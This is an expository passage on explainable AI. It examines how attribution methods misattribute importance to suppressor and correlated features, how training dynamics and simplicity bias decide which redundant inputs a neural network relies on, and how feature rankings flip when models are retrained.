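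At the highest signal strength, logistic regression and a single-layer neural network both classified the images almost perfectly. Each explanation's score was the probability that it ranked a pixel with signal above a pixel without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, SHAP did moderately well, and the pattern method came close to 1. Permutation importance rated the upper-right corner, which had no signal, as more important than the lower-left corner, which had signal and no distractor.

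The pattern scores high largely because of the benchmark's design, which counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class. In linear data, the covariance measures exactly this association. The low scores are more informative because they show that most methods can point to the wrong part of an image even when the model is simple and almost always right.

### Nonlinear tasks and neural networks

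Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to nonlinear problems. They generated data sets of 40,000 images, each with 64 × 64 pixels, in which a model had to recognise T-shaped and L-shaped blocks against a noisy background. There were four tasks:

- Linear: a T in one fixed position or an L in another, added to the background.
- Multiplicative: the same shapes, multiplied with the background.
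- Moving shapes: a T or an L in any position, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- XOR: both shapes in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign.

The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, so pixels just outside a shape carry information about the background under it and can act as suppressors. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model on the linear task, and both a fully connected and a convolutional network on all four tasks. Average test accuracy was at least 85% in every case. They compared 16 attribution methods with simple baselines that ignore the model.

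The models seem to have used the suppressors. In the linear task, accuracy rose from about 90% with independent noise to almost 100% with smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter. But explanations got worse in most cases, with more of the attribution falling outside the shapes. They worsened most for moving shapes. With smoothed noise, a standard edge-detection filter located the shapes better than nearly all the attribution methods in both the moving-shape and XOR tasks. Networks with similar accuracy could also have very different explanations.

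The comparison between backgrounds is not perfectly controlled, because Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes separately for each background to keep accuracy high. Only the XOR task used the same strength for both kinds of noise.

A follow-up experiment provides more evidence that correlation is responsible. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) transformed smaller 8 × 8 images to remove the correlations between their pixels, then trained new models on them. With three of the five transformations, average explanation scores returned almost to the level for independent noise, but the improvement varied considerably between attribution methods.

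Whitening, as this kind of transformation is known, can mix a suppressor with other features instead of removing it. In Haufe's two-feature example, symmetric whitening replaces x₂ with (3x₂ − x₁)/√5. The new feature is associated with the target because it contains part of x₁, and the best model gives it half as much weight as the other whitened feature. An explanation can correctly credit this new feature, but that credit does not apply to the original x₂.

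Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, show algebraically how a nonlinear model can use a suppressor. Two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, determine the class by whether they have the same sign. The features are

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d

where d is noise. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. The derivative of this product with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, so the gradient almost always credits the noise measurement. LIME and Kernel SHAP did so too in a simulation.

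Their own method, PatternLocal, applies the pattern idea to a linear approximation of the model around one input. It reduced the suppressor's attribution almost to zero in this example and clearly outperformed other attribution methods on the XOR and moving-shape tasks. But for moving shapes on smoothed noise, it did no better than the edge filters. The researchers also tuned every method's settings using the known positions of the shapes, which an analyst would not have in practice.

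As in the linear case, neural networks use suppressors, and common attribution methods credit these features. The pattern method works less well for networks than for linear models. PatternNet, an earlier extension of the method to networks, did well on the linear task and best of all on XOR, where both shapes are always present in fixed positions. It did worse when the shapes moved from image to image. The method relies on a feature having the same relationship to the signal across many images, but a pixel that lies on the T in one image may be background in the next.

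Defining important features by their association with the class also causes problems in nonlinear tasks. In the XOR task, a pixel inside a shape is equally likely to be bright or dark in both classes, so on its own it has no association with the class. Testing each pixel individually for association would therefore reject every pixel, even though the shapes completely determine the class. The benchmark avoids this by counting pixels as important if they belong to a shape, which is reasonable but requires knowing how the images were made.

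### What "important" should mean

One objection to these benchmarks is that the model does use the suppressor. In Haufe's example, raising the recorded value of x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, and removing x₂ halves the best achievable R². Chen and colleagues argue that most applications need explanations that are true to the model. By that standard, crediting x₂ is correct, and giving it zero would omit half of the formula.

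Haufe and colleagues reply that, besides learning a model's formula, people use explanations to check a model against expert knowledge, discover new relationships and choose what to change in the world. In all three, people assume that an important feature is associated with the target. In the blood-pressure example, a doctor who saw that age was important might conclude that age affects the risk of the disease. If the doctor already knew that it does not, they might reject a good model.

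Wilming and colleagues therefore propose the statistical association property as a minimum requirement for such uses: a method should credit a feature only when that feature is associated with the target. They base this on how papers on explainable AI describe the purpose of explanations, not on measurements of how users interpret them. They say they believe people typically assume that a credited feature is associated with the target. This is plausible, but a developer deciding which inputs to keep would have little reason to read a score this way.

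The two sides are answering different questions, and in Haufe's example each question has a clear answer:

| Question about x₂ | Answer | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if someone edits the recorded value? | Yes, by −1 per unit | Gradient or marginal SHAP |
| Does x₂ help predict the target on its own? | No | Pattern or marginal plot |
| Does x₂ help once x₁ is known? | Yes, R² rises from 0.5 to 1 | Dropping x₂ and refitting |
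| Does the target change if someone changes the noise itself? | No | Causal knowledge |

Haufe and colleagues accept that no single explanation can meet everyone's needs. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* likewise states that no single score can show both whether a feature is associated with the target on its own and whether it adds information beyond the other features. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for feature importance, says that the second kind of association is much harder to estimate.

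The difference matters when a regulator finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. The regulator cannot tell from the weight alone whether the model is using sex to predict job performance or to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from a test score. The second use would make the model's output less dependent on sex.

*cc-Shapley* gives a made-up example in which patients eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose, but breakfast has no effect on who has diabetes. Under the example's formula, a patient with a glucose reading of 130 has a 99% chance of diabetes after eating 20 g of carbohydrates, but less than a 0.1% chance after eating 100 g, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast appear to protect against diabetes.

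The proposed correction calculates how well breakfast would predict diabetes if someone had set the glucose level artificially instead of observing it. Breakfast would then have no predictive value, so its attribution is zero. In an XOR problem where two features cause the target, the same calculation still credits both, even though neither is associated with the target on its own. An association test would reject breakfast and both XOR features, so distinguishing a suppressor from a real cause requires knowing the direction of the causal effects.

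## How training chooses among redundant inputs

When two inputs carry the same information, many models fit the data equally well, so something other than the fit determines which model the analyst gets. In least squares with nearly identical inputs, the choice depends on random errors in the sample. In neural networks, it also depends on the starting weights, the number of layers, the length of training and how easily the network can learn each input.

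### Gradient descent on two copies

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The simplest network is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Each update to a weight is proportional to the average product of the prediction error and that weight's input. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, both weights receive the same update at every step, so the difference between them never changes.

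Suppose two weights start at 0.3 and −0.1 and must sum to 1 to fit the data. Their sum has to rise by 0.8, so training raises each by 0.4, to 0.7 and 0.3. A run that starts at −0.1 and 0.3 ends at 0.3 and 0.7 and fits just as well. If both weights start at zero, they end at 0.5 each, the same split as in ridge regression.

When two features are near-copies, the data still determine the difference between their weights, but gradient descent learns it slowly. For two standardised features with correlation r, the sum of the weights approaches its least-squares value at a rate proportional to 1 + r, and the difference at a rate proportional to 1 − r. At r = 0.95, the difference therefore takes 39 times as long (1.95/0.05). When the sum has covered 99% of the distance to its final value, the difference has covered only 11%.

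*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) derives the general rule for one-layer linear networks, which learn each independent direction in the data at a speed proportional to the variation in that direction. Directions with little variation also pick up the most noise if training continues, which is one reason to stop early.

When training stops early, the final weights can depend more on the starting weights than on the sample. The next table shows the results of gradient descent on the four-applicant samples, where both true coefficients are 1. Training stops when the sum of the weights has moved 99% of the way to the value it would eventually reach. Each cell gives the weights on loan and repayment.

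| Starting weights | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.17 and 0.81 | 0.81 and 1.17 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.61 and 0.37 | 1.25 and 0.73 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.73 and 1.25 | 0.37 and 1.61 |
| Any, with unlimited training | 2.50 and −0.50 | −0.50 and 2.50 |

When the weights start at zero, early stopping works much like a ridge penalty. The weights stay close together, and which one is larger depends on the sample. With the unequal starting weights, the input that starts with the larger weight also ends with the larger weight in both samples.

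Advani and Saxe call the directions in which the inputs do not vary a frozen subspace. Within it, the weights keep their starting values however long training lasts. Such directions arise when features are exact copies of one another or when there are too few examples. With 1,000 features and 200 examples, at least 800 directions do not vary in the sample, even if the features are independent in the population.

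### The effect of depth

Adding a layer can change this rule. Suppose the network computes each weight as the square of a trainable number, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂². This is equivalent to a two-layer network in which each input has its own path to the output. A change in u₁ now affects the prediction in proportion to u₁, so larger weights grow faster. When the inputs are exact copies and the steps are small, both weights grow by the same percentage, which preserves their ratio instead of their difference. If they start at 0.04 and 0.01 and must reach a sum of 1, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent* (2020) treats this link between squared weights and multiplicative updates as one case of a general equivalence.

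The result depends on how the layers connect the inputs. All the networks in this table start with weights of 0.04 and 0.01 on two exact copies:

| Structure of the network | Final weights |
|---|---|
| One layer | 0.515 and 0.485 |
| Two fully connected linear layers | 0.56 and 0.44 |
| Separate paths, each weight a square | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| Separate paths, each weight a cube | 0.95 and 0.05 |

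The second row follows from an equation for deep linear networks that He, Tsai and Ward (2022) use in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*. The equation assumes that the layers start in balance with each other. The first-layer weights keep their initial differences, but the second layer magnifies those differences as its weights grow.

Random starting weights therefore matter far more when growth is multiplicative. In a one-layer network whose weights start with a standard deviation of 0.01, each copy ends with between 49% and 51% of the total in most runs. When growth is multiplicative and u₁ and u₂ start as independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, one copy ends with more than 90% of the total in 41% of runs.

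*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses a version of the squared model that also allows negative coefficients and starts with all of them at zero. It shows that the initial scale of the underlying numbers determines which perfectly fitting solution training reaches. A very large scale produces the lazy (or kernel) regime, in which training reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as with ridge. A very small scale produces the rich regime, in which it reaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, as with the lasso. In the lazy regime, small relative changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the network behaves almost like a one-layer model.

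The lasso-like limit is hard to reach in practice because it requires an exponentially small starting scale. Deeper models approach it faster. Woodworth and colleagues found qualitatively similar behaviour in deep nonlinear networks.

Multiplicative growth also amplifies any advantage in learning speed. Suppose that x₂ is always twice x₁ because the lender records repayment in a smaller unit. A one-layer network whose weights start at zero learns to draw 80% of its prediction from x₂. With squared weights that both start at 0.01, the share is 93%, and with a start of 0.0001 it is over 99%. Standardising the inputs removes this advantage, but one input can also be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to scale.

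### Gradients in directions the data never vary in

In a fully connected first layer, every update to a hidden unit's weights is a combination of training input vectors. If two input features are always equal, their weights change by the same amount, so the gap between them keeps its starting value in every hidden unit. These gaps do not affect predictions on real cases, where the two features are equal, but later layers combine them into the difference between the features' gradients. That difference therefore partly reflects the weights' random initialization.

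Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that this part of the gradient can be large. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Training adjusted only the first layer. Suppose that k of the m hidden units are active for a given input, and that the data do not vary in ℓ of the d input directions. With high probability, the gradient in the unvaried directions has a length of at least

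√(kℓ/(2md))

If half the units are active and the training data don't vary along half the directions, this is 0.35, regardless of the number of training examples or the length of training. Small steps along those directions can reverse the network's classification, even though they make the input no more like a real case of the other class. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing squared weights reduces the effect.

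When two inputs are copies, the problem only partly affects input times gradient. Both inputs have the same value, so the frozen gap between their weights raises one attribution and lowers the other by the same amount. The total stays correct, but the split is partly random. In saliency maps that show absolute gradients, these errors no longer cancel when an analyst adds up the attributions.

Real data usually vary a little in every direction. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, 153 directions do. Learning continues in the remaining directions, but slowly.

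When inputs vary only a little in some direction, training needs many examples to determine the coefficient on it. He et al. show that in linear regression, the number needed to keep this coefficient under control is inversely proportional to the variance in that direction. For two standardised features with correlation r, halving 1 − r doubles the number. The training time for linear networks grows in the same way, and ReLU networks needed many more examples in their experiments. Deliberately adding noise to the inputs makes a network less sensitive to these directions, but also somewhat less accurate.

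### Networks that use only the easiest feature

Features can be redundant without being copies of each other, as when several each predict the target perfectly. The network may still need to learn a more complicated rule to use some of them than others. Networks tend to rely on the feature that requires the simplest rule, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this with synthetic data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. One feature separated two classes with a single threshold. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated across five intervals, so a classifier needed four thresholds. Any one feature was enough for perfect accuracy. The researchers then measured how much the networks depended on each kind of feature by randomising its values, much as permutation importance does.

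Randomising the simple feature reduced the score for separating the classes to 0.5, the level of chance, while randomising all the complex features together left it at 1.0. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and in fully connected networks it held even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. When the simple feature was absent, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

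The same happened with images that placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. In another synthetic test, fully connected networks used only the simple feature, even though it allowed 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%.

Correlation statistics can miss this kind of redundancy. In a simplified data set, one feature is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A second feature is 0 in one class and either +1 or −1 in the other. If the second feature's +1 and −1 values are equally common, the two features have a correlation of zero and a VIF of 1, although either one alone determines the class. Shah and colleagues proved that when networks with one hidden layer are trained on this data, the weights on the second feature stay close to their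 starting values.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to a broad range of datasets whose features are independent within each class. If a straight boundary on one feature separates the classes by a wide enough margin, an extremely wide network in the rich regime depends on that feature alone, even when many other features could also separate them. The proof assumes that training converges.

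Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images of objects that varied in shape, colour and texture. When two of these attributes predicted the label equally well, the researchers tested how accurately a linear classifier could recover each one from the trained network's internal activity. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks, so an analyst could have predicted the preference before training. Recovering an attribute shows that the network represents it, but this is weaker evidence that the output depends on it than Shah and colleagues' randomisation test.

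A second experiment by Hermann and Lampinen did test dependence. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits containing an easy feature and a harder one. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks already preferred the easy one when it matched only 80% of the time.

One explanation is that learning the easy feature removes the error that would otherwise drive learning of the harder one. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses this to explain why networks trained on images that differ mainly in texture learned from a few low-frequency components (gradual changes in brightness), although the fine detail predicted the label better.

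### More data, other architectures and other optimizers

The 2020 experiments left open when a network would switch to a harder feature that predicts better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network acts like a program that compresses the training labels as far as possible. For N examples, the total cost of a model is

bits to describe the model + N × extra bits needed per label

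For example, suppose a simple model takes 200 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per label, while a complex one takes 2,000 bits and needs 0.1. The complex model needs fewer bits in total only above 9,000 examples. If the two features predict equally well, the extra bits per label are the same, so the simpler feature needs fewer bits in total at every sample size.

To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits as small or large, with colour and small watermarks as alternative clues. They varied how reliable the clues were and how many watermark patterns a network had to learn, then used permutation importance to find the sample size at which the dominant feature changed. Across settings, the predicted and observed sample sizes had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually, where the theory predicts a sudden change.

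The theory measures a feature's complexity by how many examples the same kind of network needs to learn it alone. It therefore uses separate trials to predict which feature a network will rely on, but does not explain why one feature is easier to learn. It also compares only models that use different features, so it does not cover a network that relies on several at once. The result still matters for attribution because collecting more data near the switching point can systematically change how features rank, whereas in regression more data only reduces random variation.

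Architecture also affects which features a network can learn. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected networks. Each feature was a string of bits, and the label depended on whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions was odd or even. Transformers did better with unreliable labels, while MLPs did better with long strings, which make the rule harder to learn. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) attributes transformers' difficulty with some noisy problems to a bias towards simple functions.

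In data with two competing features, both of Paren's architectures, MLPs and transformers, learned to use the better one given at least 80,000 examples. In a harder test, five easy features each matched the label 60% of the time and a sixth always matched it. With 8,000 examples, neither architecture learned to use the sixth when its string was long. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the MLPs improved but the transformers often did worse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and used different learning rates and penalties.

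The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects each input's share. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. In the example where x₂ is twice x₁, this gives both weights equal updates and reduces the share of x₂ in a one-layer network from 80% to 67%.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in nonlinear networks. In its synthetic data, one feature nearly separated the classes with a straight boundary, and a second allowed a better, bent boundary. Plain gradient descent used only the first feature, while Adam used both. Adam also gave better results on six benchmarks with misleading easy features. Adam weakens the bias but doesn't remove it. Hermann and Lampinen trained their image networks with Adam and still found strong preferences.

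In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in successive rounds on the images that combine digits and photographs, using a modified form of gradient descent designed to make them learn other features. Networks from later rounds contained substantially more information about the photographs. Related methods for language models did no better than combining ordinary networks trained from different random starts.

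### When to expect each kind of split

If one redundant input is easier to learn, simplicity bias should make training favour it from almost any starting weights and in almost any sample. Gradients, marginal SHAP and permutation importance should then concentrate on the same input in every run, contrary to what regression suggests.

Some indirect evidence supports this repeatability. Hermann and Lampinen found that the internal representations of separately trained networks were more alike when the task depended on an easier feature. The average similarity was 0.62 for networks that classified shape and 0.41 for those that classified texture. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that statistics computed from attribution maps stayed stable across random seeds for two image networks that could use misleading clues. These statistics summarise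 many maps, so individual maps may still have varied.

The expected outcome depends on the inputs and the training:

| Situation | Expected split of weight | Effect of training again |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies, one layer, small starting weights | nearly even | little change |
| Exact copies, one layer, large starting weights | uneven | changes with the starting weights |
| Exact copies, separate multiplicative paths | often concentrated on one copy | changes with the starting weights |
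| Near-copies, one layer, training stopped early | close to the starting difference | changes mainly with the starting weights |
| Near-copies, one layer, training completed without a penalty | the least-squares split | changes only with new data |
| One input clearly easier to learn | concentrated on the easier input | little change |

Most practical networks fall between these cases. Neighbouring pixels or two similar sensors are about equally easy to learn, so how the network divides its reliance between them is likely to depend on the starting weights and the sample. A colour and a shape that predict the same label differ in how easy they are to learn, so the network is more likely to favour the same one each time it is trained.

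An attribution that concentrates on one feature and repeats across training runs can still mislead an analyst who wants to learn about the data. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the trained networks relied on a simple feature and not on the complex ones, although any one of the complex features could predict the label perfectly. Retraining with new seeds or averaging over several networks would not have revealed that the complex features were predictive, because ensembles relied on the same simple feature. Removing that feature and retraining did reveal it.

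## What changes when models are fitted again

Retraining a model shows how much an explanation depends on chance. Fits can differ in their training sample, in the random choices made during training, and in the cases on which the analyst computes attributions. The regression formulas cover only the variation that comes from the training sample. Experiments on neural networks usually change the random seed, which sets the starting weights, so they only partly test the regression predictions.

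### Flip rates

A flip rate measures how often two features swap rank when the model is trained again. Caraker and colleagues calculate it either as the share of models in the minority or as the share of model pairs that disagree. Suppose an analyst trains 20 models, and 18 rank loan above repayment while 2 rank them the other way. The minority share is 2 out of 20, or 10%, and the share of disagreeing pairs is 36 out of 190, or 19%. Only the share of disagreeing pairs can exceed 50%, and only slightly. Caraker and colleagues call two features unstable if their flip rate is above 10%, so the choice of version affects how many feature pairs count as unstable.

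Regression provides flip rates for comparison. If the true coefficients of two standardised features with correlation r differ by δ, the probability that a new sample puts the features in the wrong order is approximately

Φ(−δ/√(2σ²/(n(1 − r))))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With true coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9 and σ = 1, this gives:

| Correlation | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
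|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 44% | 33% | 8% |

The probability of a flip depends on n and r only through the product n(1 − r), so ten times as many cases make up for a rise in correlation from 0.9 to 0.99. If the true coefficients are equal, the probability is 50% in every cell, including the cells for uncorrelated features. Correlation raises the flip rate only when features differ in importance, so a rate near 50% is not evidence that correlation caused the flips.

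### Sea-temperature maps with known attributions

In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) built a test with known correct attributions. The inputs were synthetic maps of sea-surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, and the correlations between cells came from real monthly records. The target was a sum of 460 functions, one for each cell, so a cell's true contribution was the value of its own function.

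They then strengthened the correlations in steps to get nine levels. At each step, the new correlation matrix was a weighted average of the previous one and a matrix in which every correlation is 1. For each level they generated four data sets, of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps, and trained ten networks on each, 360 in all. The ten networks in a set differed only in their random starting weights.

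Krell and colleagues explained the networks with input times gradient and with SHAP. For each map, they calculated the correlation between a network's attributions and the true ones, and between the attributions of different networks.

With 1,000 training maps, average agreement with the true attributions did not fall as the inputs became more correlated, and at first it rose. Krell and colleagues put the rise down to an easier task, since stronger correlation makes the values in a map more alike. But the agreement scores became much more spread out, and the spread increased sharply from the sixth level onwards. The typical explanation was better at high correlation than at low, yet more explanations were poor. Agreement between networks followed the same pattern.

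More data removed most of this effect. With a million maps, the attributions closely matched the true ones at every correlation level. The regression case did not settle whether a larger sample would reduce differences caused by starting weights, but here it did. This may be because a larger sample gives the network more information about the small differences between neighbouring cells, and often more weight updates in which to learn them.

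Each correlation level had its own randomly generated target function, so differences between levels may not be due to correlation alone. The spread of scores reflects differences between maps as well as between networks.

Attributions also spread over more cells as correlation rose, even with a million maps. Ridge regression similarly splits weight among correlated features, whereas the lasso tends to select one of them.

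### Different networks or worse explanations?

Poor agreement with the true attributions could mean that the networks had learned different functions, or that the attribution methods described the networks badly. Krell and colleagues blame the learned functions for two reasons.

One reason is that the explanations stayed about equally faithful to the networks. The first test of this set 50 randomly chosen cells to zero, compared the change in the output with the total attribution of those cells, and repeated this 30 times. The second changed one cell at a time. Scores on both tests barely changed as correlation rose. If the attribution methods had been failing, the attributions should have become worse at predicting the changes in the output.

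These tests set some cells to zero but leave their neighbours unchanged, which breaks the correlations between them. SHAP does much the same when it fills in missing features. An explanation distorted by unrealistic inputs could therefore still pass, because the test evaluates the network on similarly unrealistic inputs.

The other reason comes from grouping cells into square blocks. An analyst can treat a block as a single feature and apply SHAP to it, or apply SHAP to each cell and add up the results. The two methods matched the true attributions almost equally well. Krell and colleagues argue that one would have matched better than the other if correlation had led SHAP to misjudge individual cells.

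This is better evidence, but it may not apply to other tasks. When a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, the marginal SHAP value of a block equals the sum of its cells' values. The target here had that form, so the match suggests that the networks stayed close to it even on SHAP's artificial inputs. If a network depends on combinations of cells, the block's value and the sum may differ. In an earlier study of a network that forecasts coastal fog, some of the same researchers found that explanations changed greatly with the size of the groups and could reverse.

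Input times gradient supports the same conclusion more simply, because it involves no random sampling and always gives the same attributions for a given network and map. If two networks receive different attributions for the same map, the networks themselves must differ. SHAP uses sampling, and its results changed from run to run with 1,000 or 5,000 model evaluations but settled at 10,000, the number used in the experiment.

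### Grouped pixels

Krell and colleagues grouped cells into blocks from 1 × 1 to 8 × 8, using four of the ten networks in each set. The explanations agreed substantially better with the true attributions for 2 × 2 blocks than for single cells, and the most strongly correlated data sets tended to gain more. Agreement between networks improved similarly. Most of the disagreement therefore concerned how to divide credit among immediate neighbours, as regression predicts for near-copies.

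Grouping cells into blocks loses spatial detail, because one cannot tell from a block's total which of its cells the target depends on. With a million training maps, single-cell attributions were already accurate, so grouping had less error to correct.

In practice nobody knows the true attributions, so Krell and colleagues looked for a sign that an attribution may be wrong. Across maps, the more the ten networks' attributions agreed, the closer they were to the true ones. Disagreement between retrained networks is therefore a reason to distrust an attribution, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is right, because simplicity bias can lead every network to the same easily learned feature.

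### Boosted trees and neural networks on tumour data

Caraker and colleagues compared neural networks with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. The data describe 569 breast tumours with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. Many of the features are near-copies of each other, such as the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei.

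| | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 50 | 20 |
| Attribution method | TreeSHAP | Kernel SHAP |
| Pairs with a flip rate above 10% | 162 (37%) | 380 (87%) |
| Flip rate for the largest nuclei's perimeter and area (correlation 0.98) | 48% | 40% |

The 87% covers all pairs of features, not only correlated ones. A companion paper on boosted trees, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), reports only 21 pairs in these data with a correlation above 0.9 in absolute value. Most of the 380 unstable pairs must therefore have weaker correlations. Features of similar importance can swap rank even when they are uncorrelated, and this happens easily with only a few hundred training cases. For the highly correlated pair in the table, the networks were slightly more stable than the trees.

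The attribution methods also differed, which can greatly change the share of pairs found unstable. In another comparison on the same data, Caraker and colleagues found 41% of pairs unstable for boosted trees under SHAP but 91% under permutation importance. The gap between 37% and 87% therefore does not reliably measure how much less stable networks are.

Another weakness is that each random seed also produced a new division into training and test cases. When Caraker and colleagues kept one division for all 50 boosted models, the share of unstable feature pairs fell from 37% to 23%. They attribute the difference to the changing test cases, but the training cases had changed too, so part of it is ordinary sampling variation. The real fall may be larger, because the two figures seem to use different measures of the flip rate. The highest flip rate with the fixed division was 0.51, so it must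 be the share of model pairs that disagree about which feature ranks higher. The 37% seems to rest on the share of models that give the less common ranking, which cannot exceed 0.5 and is never higher than the first measure. They give a fixed-division figure only for trees, so it is unclear how far the 87% for networks would fall.

### Noise from SHAP itself

Kernel SHAP fills in missing features from a random set of background cases, so it can give different results for the same model. To measure this noise, Caraker and colleagues explained a single network 20 times with different background cases. With 50 background cases, 11% of pairs had a flip rate above 10%, and with 200 cases, 4% did. The highly correlated perimeter and area never swapped. Retraining made 87% of pairs unstable, about eight times as many as SHAP's sampling noise did with 50 background cases, so sampling noise cannot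 explain most of the instability.

The ratio of eight to one depends on the data set. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two sources of variation on four data sets and several kinds of model. On the two smaller data sets, with 392 and 988 cases, retraining generally changed explanations more than resampling the background did. On the two larger ones, with about 45,000 cases each, resampling the background mattered more. This is consistent with larger samples making the models more alike.

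Hwang and colleagues studied explanations of individual cases, whereas Caraker and colleagues averaged over many test cases, which cancels some of the sampling noise. An explanation of a single case can therefore be less reliable than a global ranking. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, two runs of SHAP on the same credit model and the same refused applicant gave top three reasons with no feature in common. They also show that the top features can change even when the numerical distance between two explanations is small.

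### Why a single ranking must fail

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

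The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce models that put them in opposite orders. It then takes four steps:

1. Let model A give loan a higher attribution than repayment, and let model B do the reverse.
2. A complete ranking must put one of them first. Suppose that it puts loan first.
3. A stable ranking must then put loan first for model B as well.
4. A faithful ranking must put repayment first for model B, which is a contradiction.

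If the ranking puts repayment first instead, the contradiction arises with model A. The argument does not depend on how SHAP works, so it applies to any attribution score that meets the assumption. Analysts can avoid the contradiction by giving up one property. They can either explain each model separately and accept that rankings change, or allow ties between features whose order is not reliable.

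The proof is valid, but it does not give the rate at which two features switch order between models. Correlation enters only through the assumption that both orders occur, and two uncorrelated features whose order varied between models would lead to the same contradiction. The practical question is therefore when retraining produces both orders.

Caraker and colleagues show that two features are equally likely to rank in either order if they play exactly interchangeable roles, the training method treats them alike, and random variation prevents exact ties. They add that this would remain true with infinite data and perfect estimates, but it would do so only if the training method kept adding randomness of its own however large the sample was. Least squares, for example, gives two equally important standardised features the same coefficient when data are unlimited and their correlation is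 below 1, so neither ranks first.

### Correlation and similar importance

Two features can swap rank only if they are close in importance, though they need not be equal. If Δ is the average difference between their attributions across models, and σ is now the standard deviation of that difference, the probability that a single model reverses the usual order is about Φ(−Δ/σ). This is the same calculation as for regression, with retrained models in place of new samples.

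Caraker and colleagues tested how far apart the features have to be, using boosted trees and two features with known coefficients. The columns show the difference between the coefficients, and the cells show flip rates:

| Correlation | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
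| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

As in regression, equally important features swap order about half the time at any correlation. When the correlation is higher, the difference in importance must be larger to keep the order stable. The exact thresholds are doubtful, because in a second set of runs at a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found no swaps once the difference reached 0.2, where the table shows swaps 48% of the time.

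Real data support the same condition. In the tumour data, two features with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance had a flip rate of only 2%. In loan records from Lending Club, an applicant's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, yet their order remained stable because age contributed about three times as much. A high correlation or VIF is therefore not enough to predict that a ranking will change.

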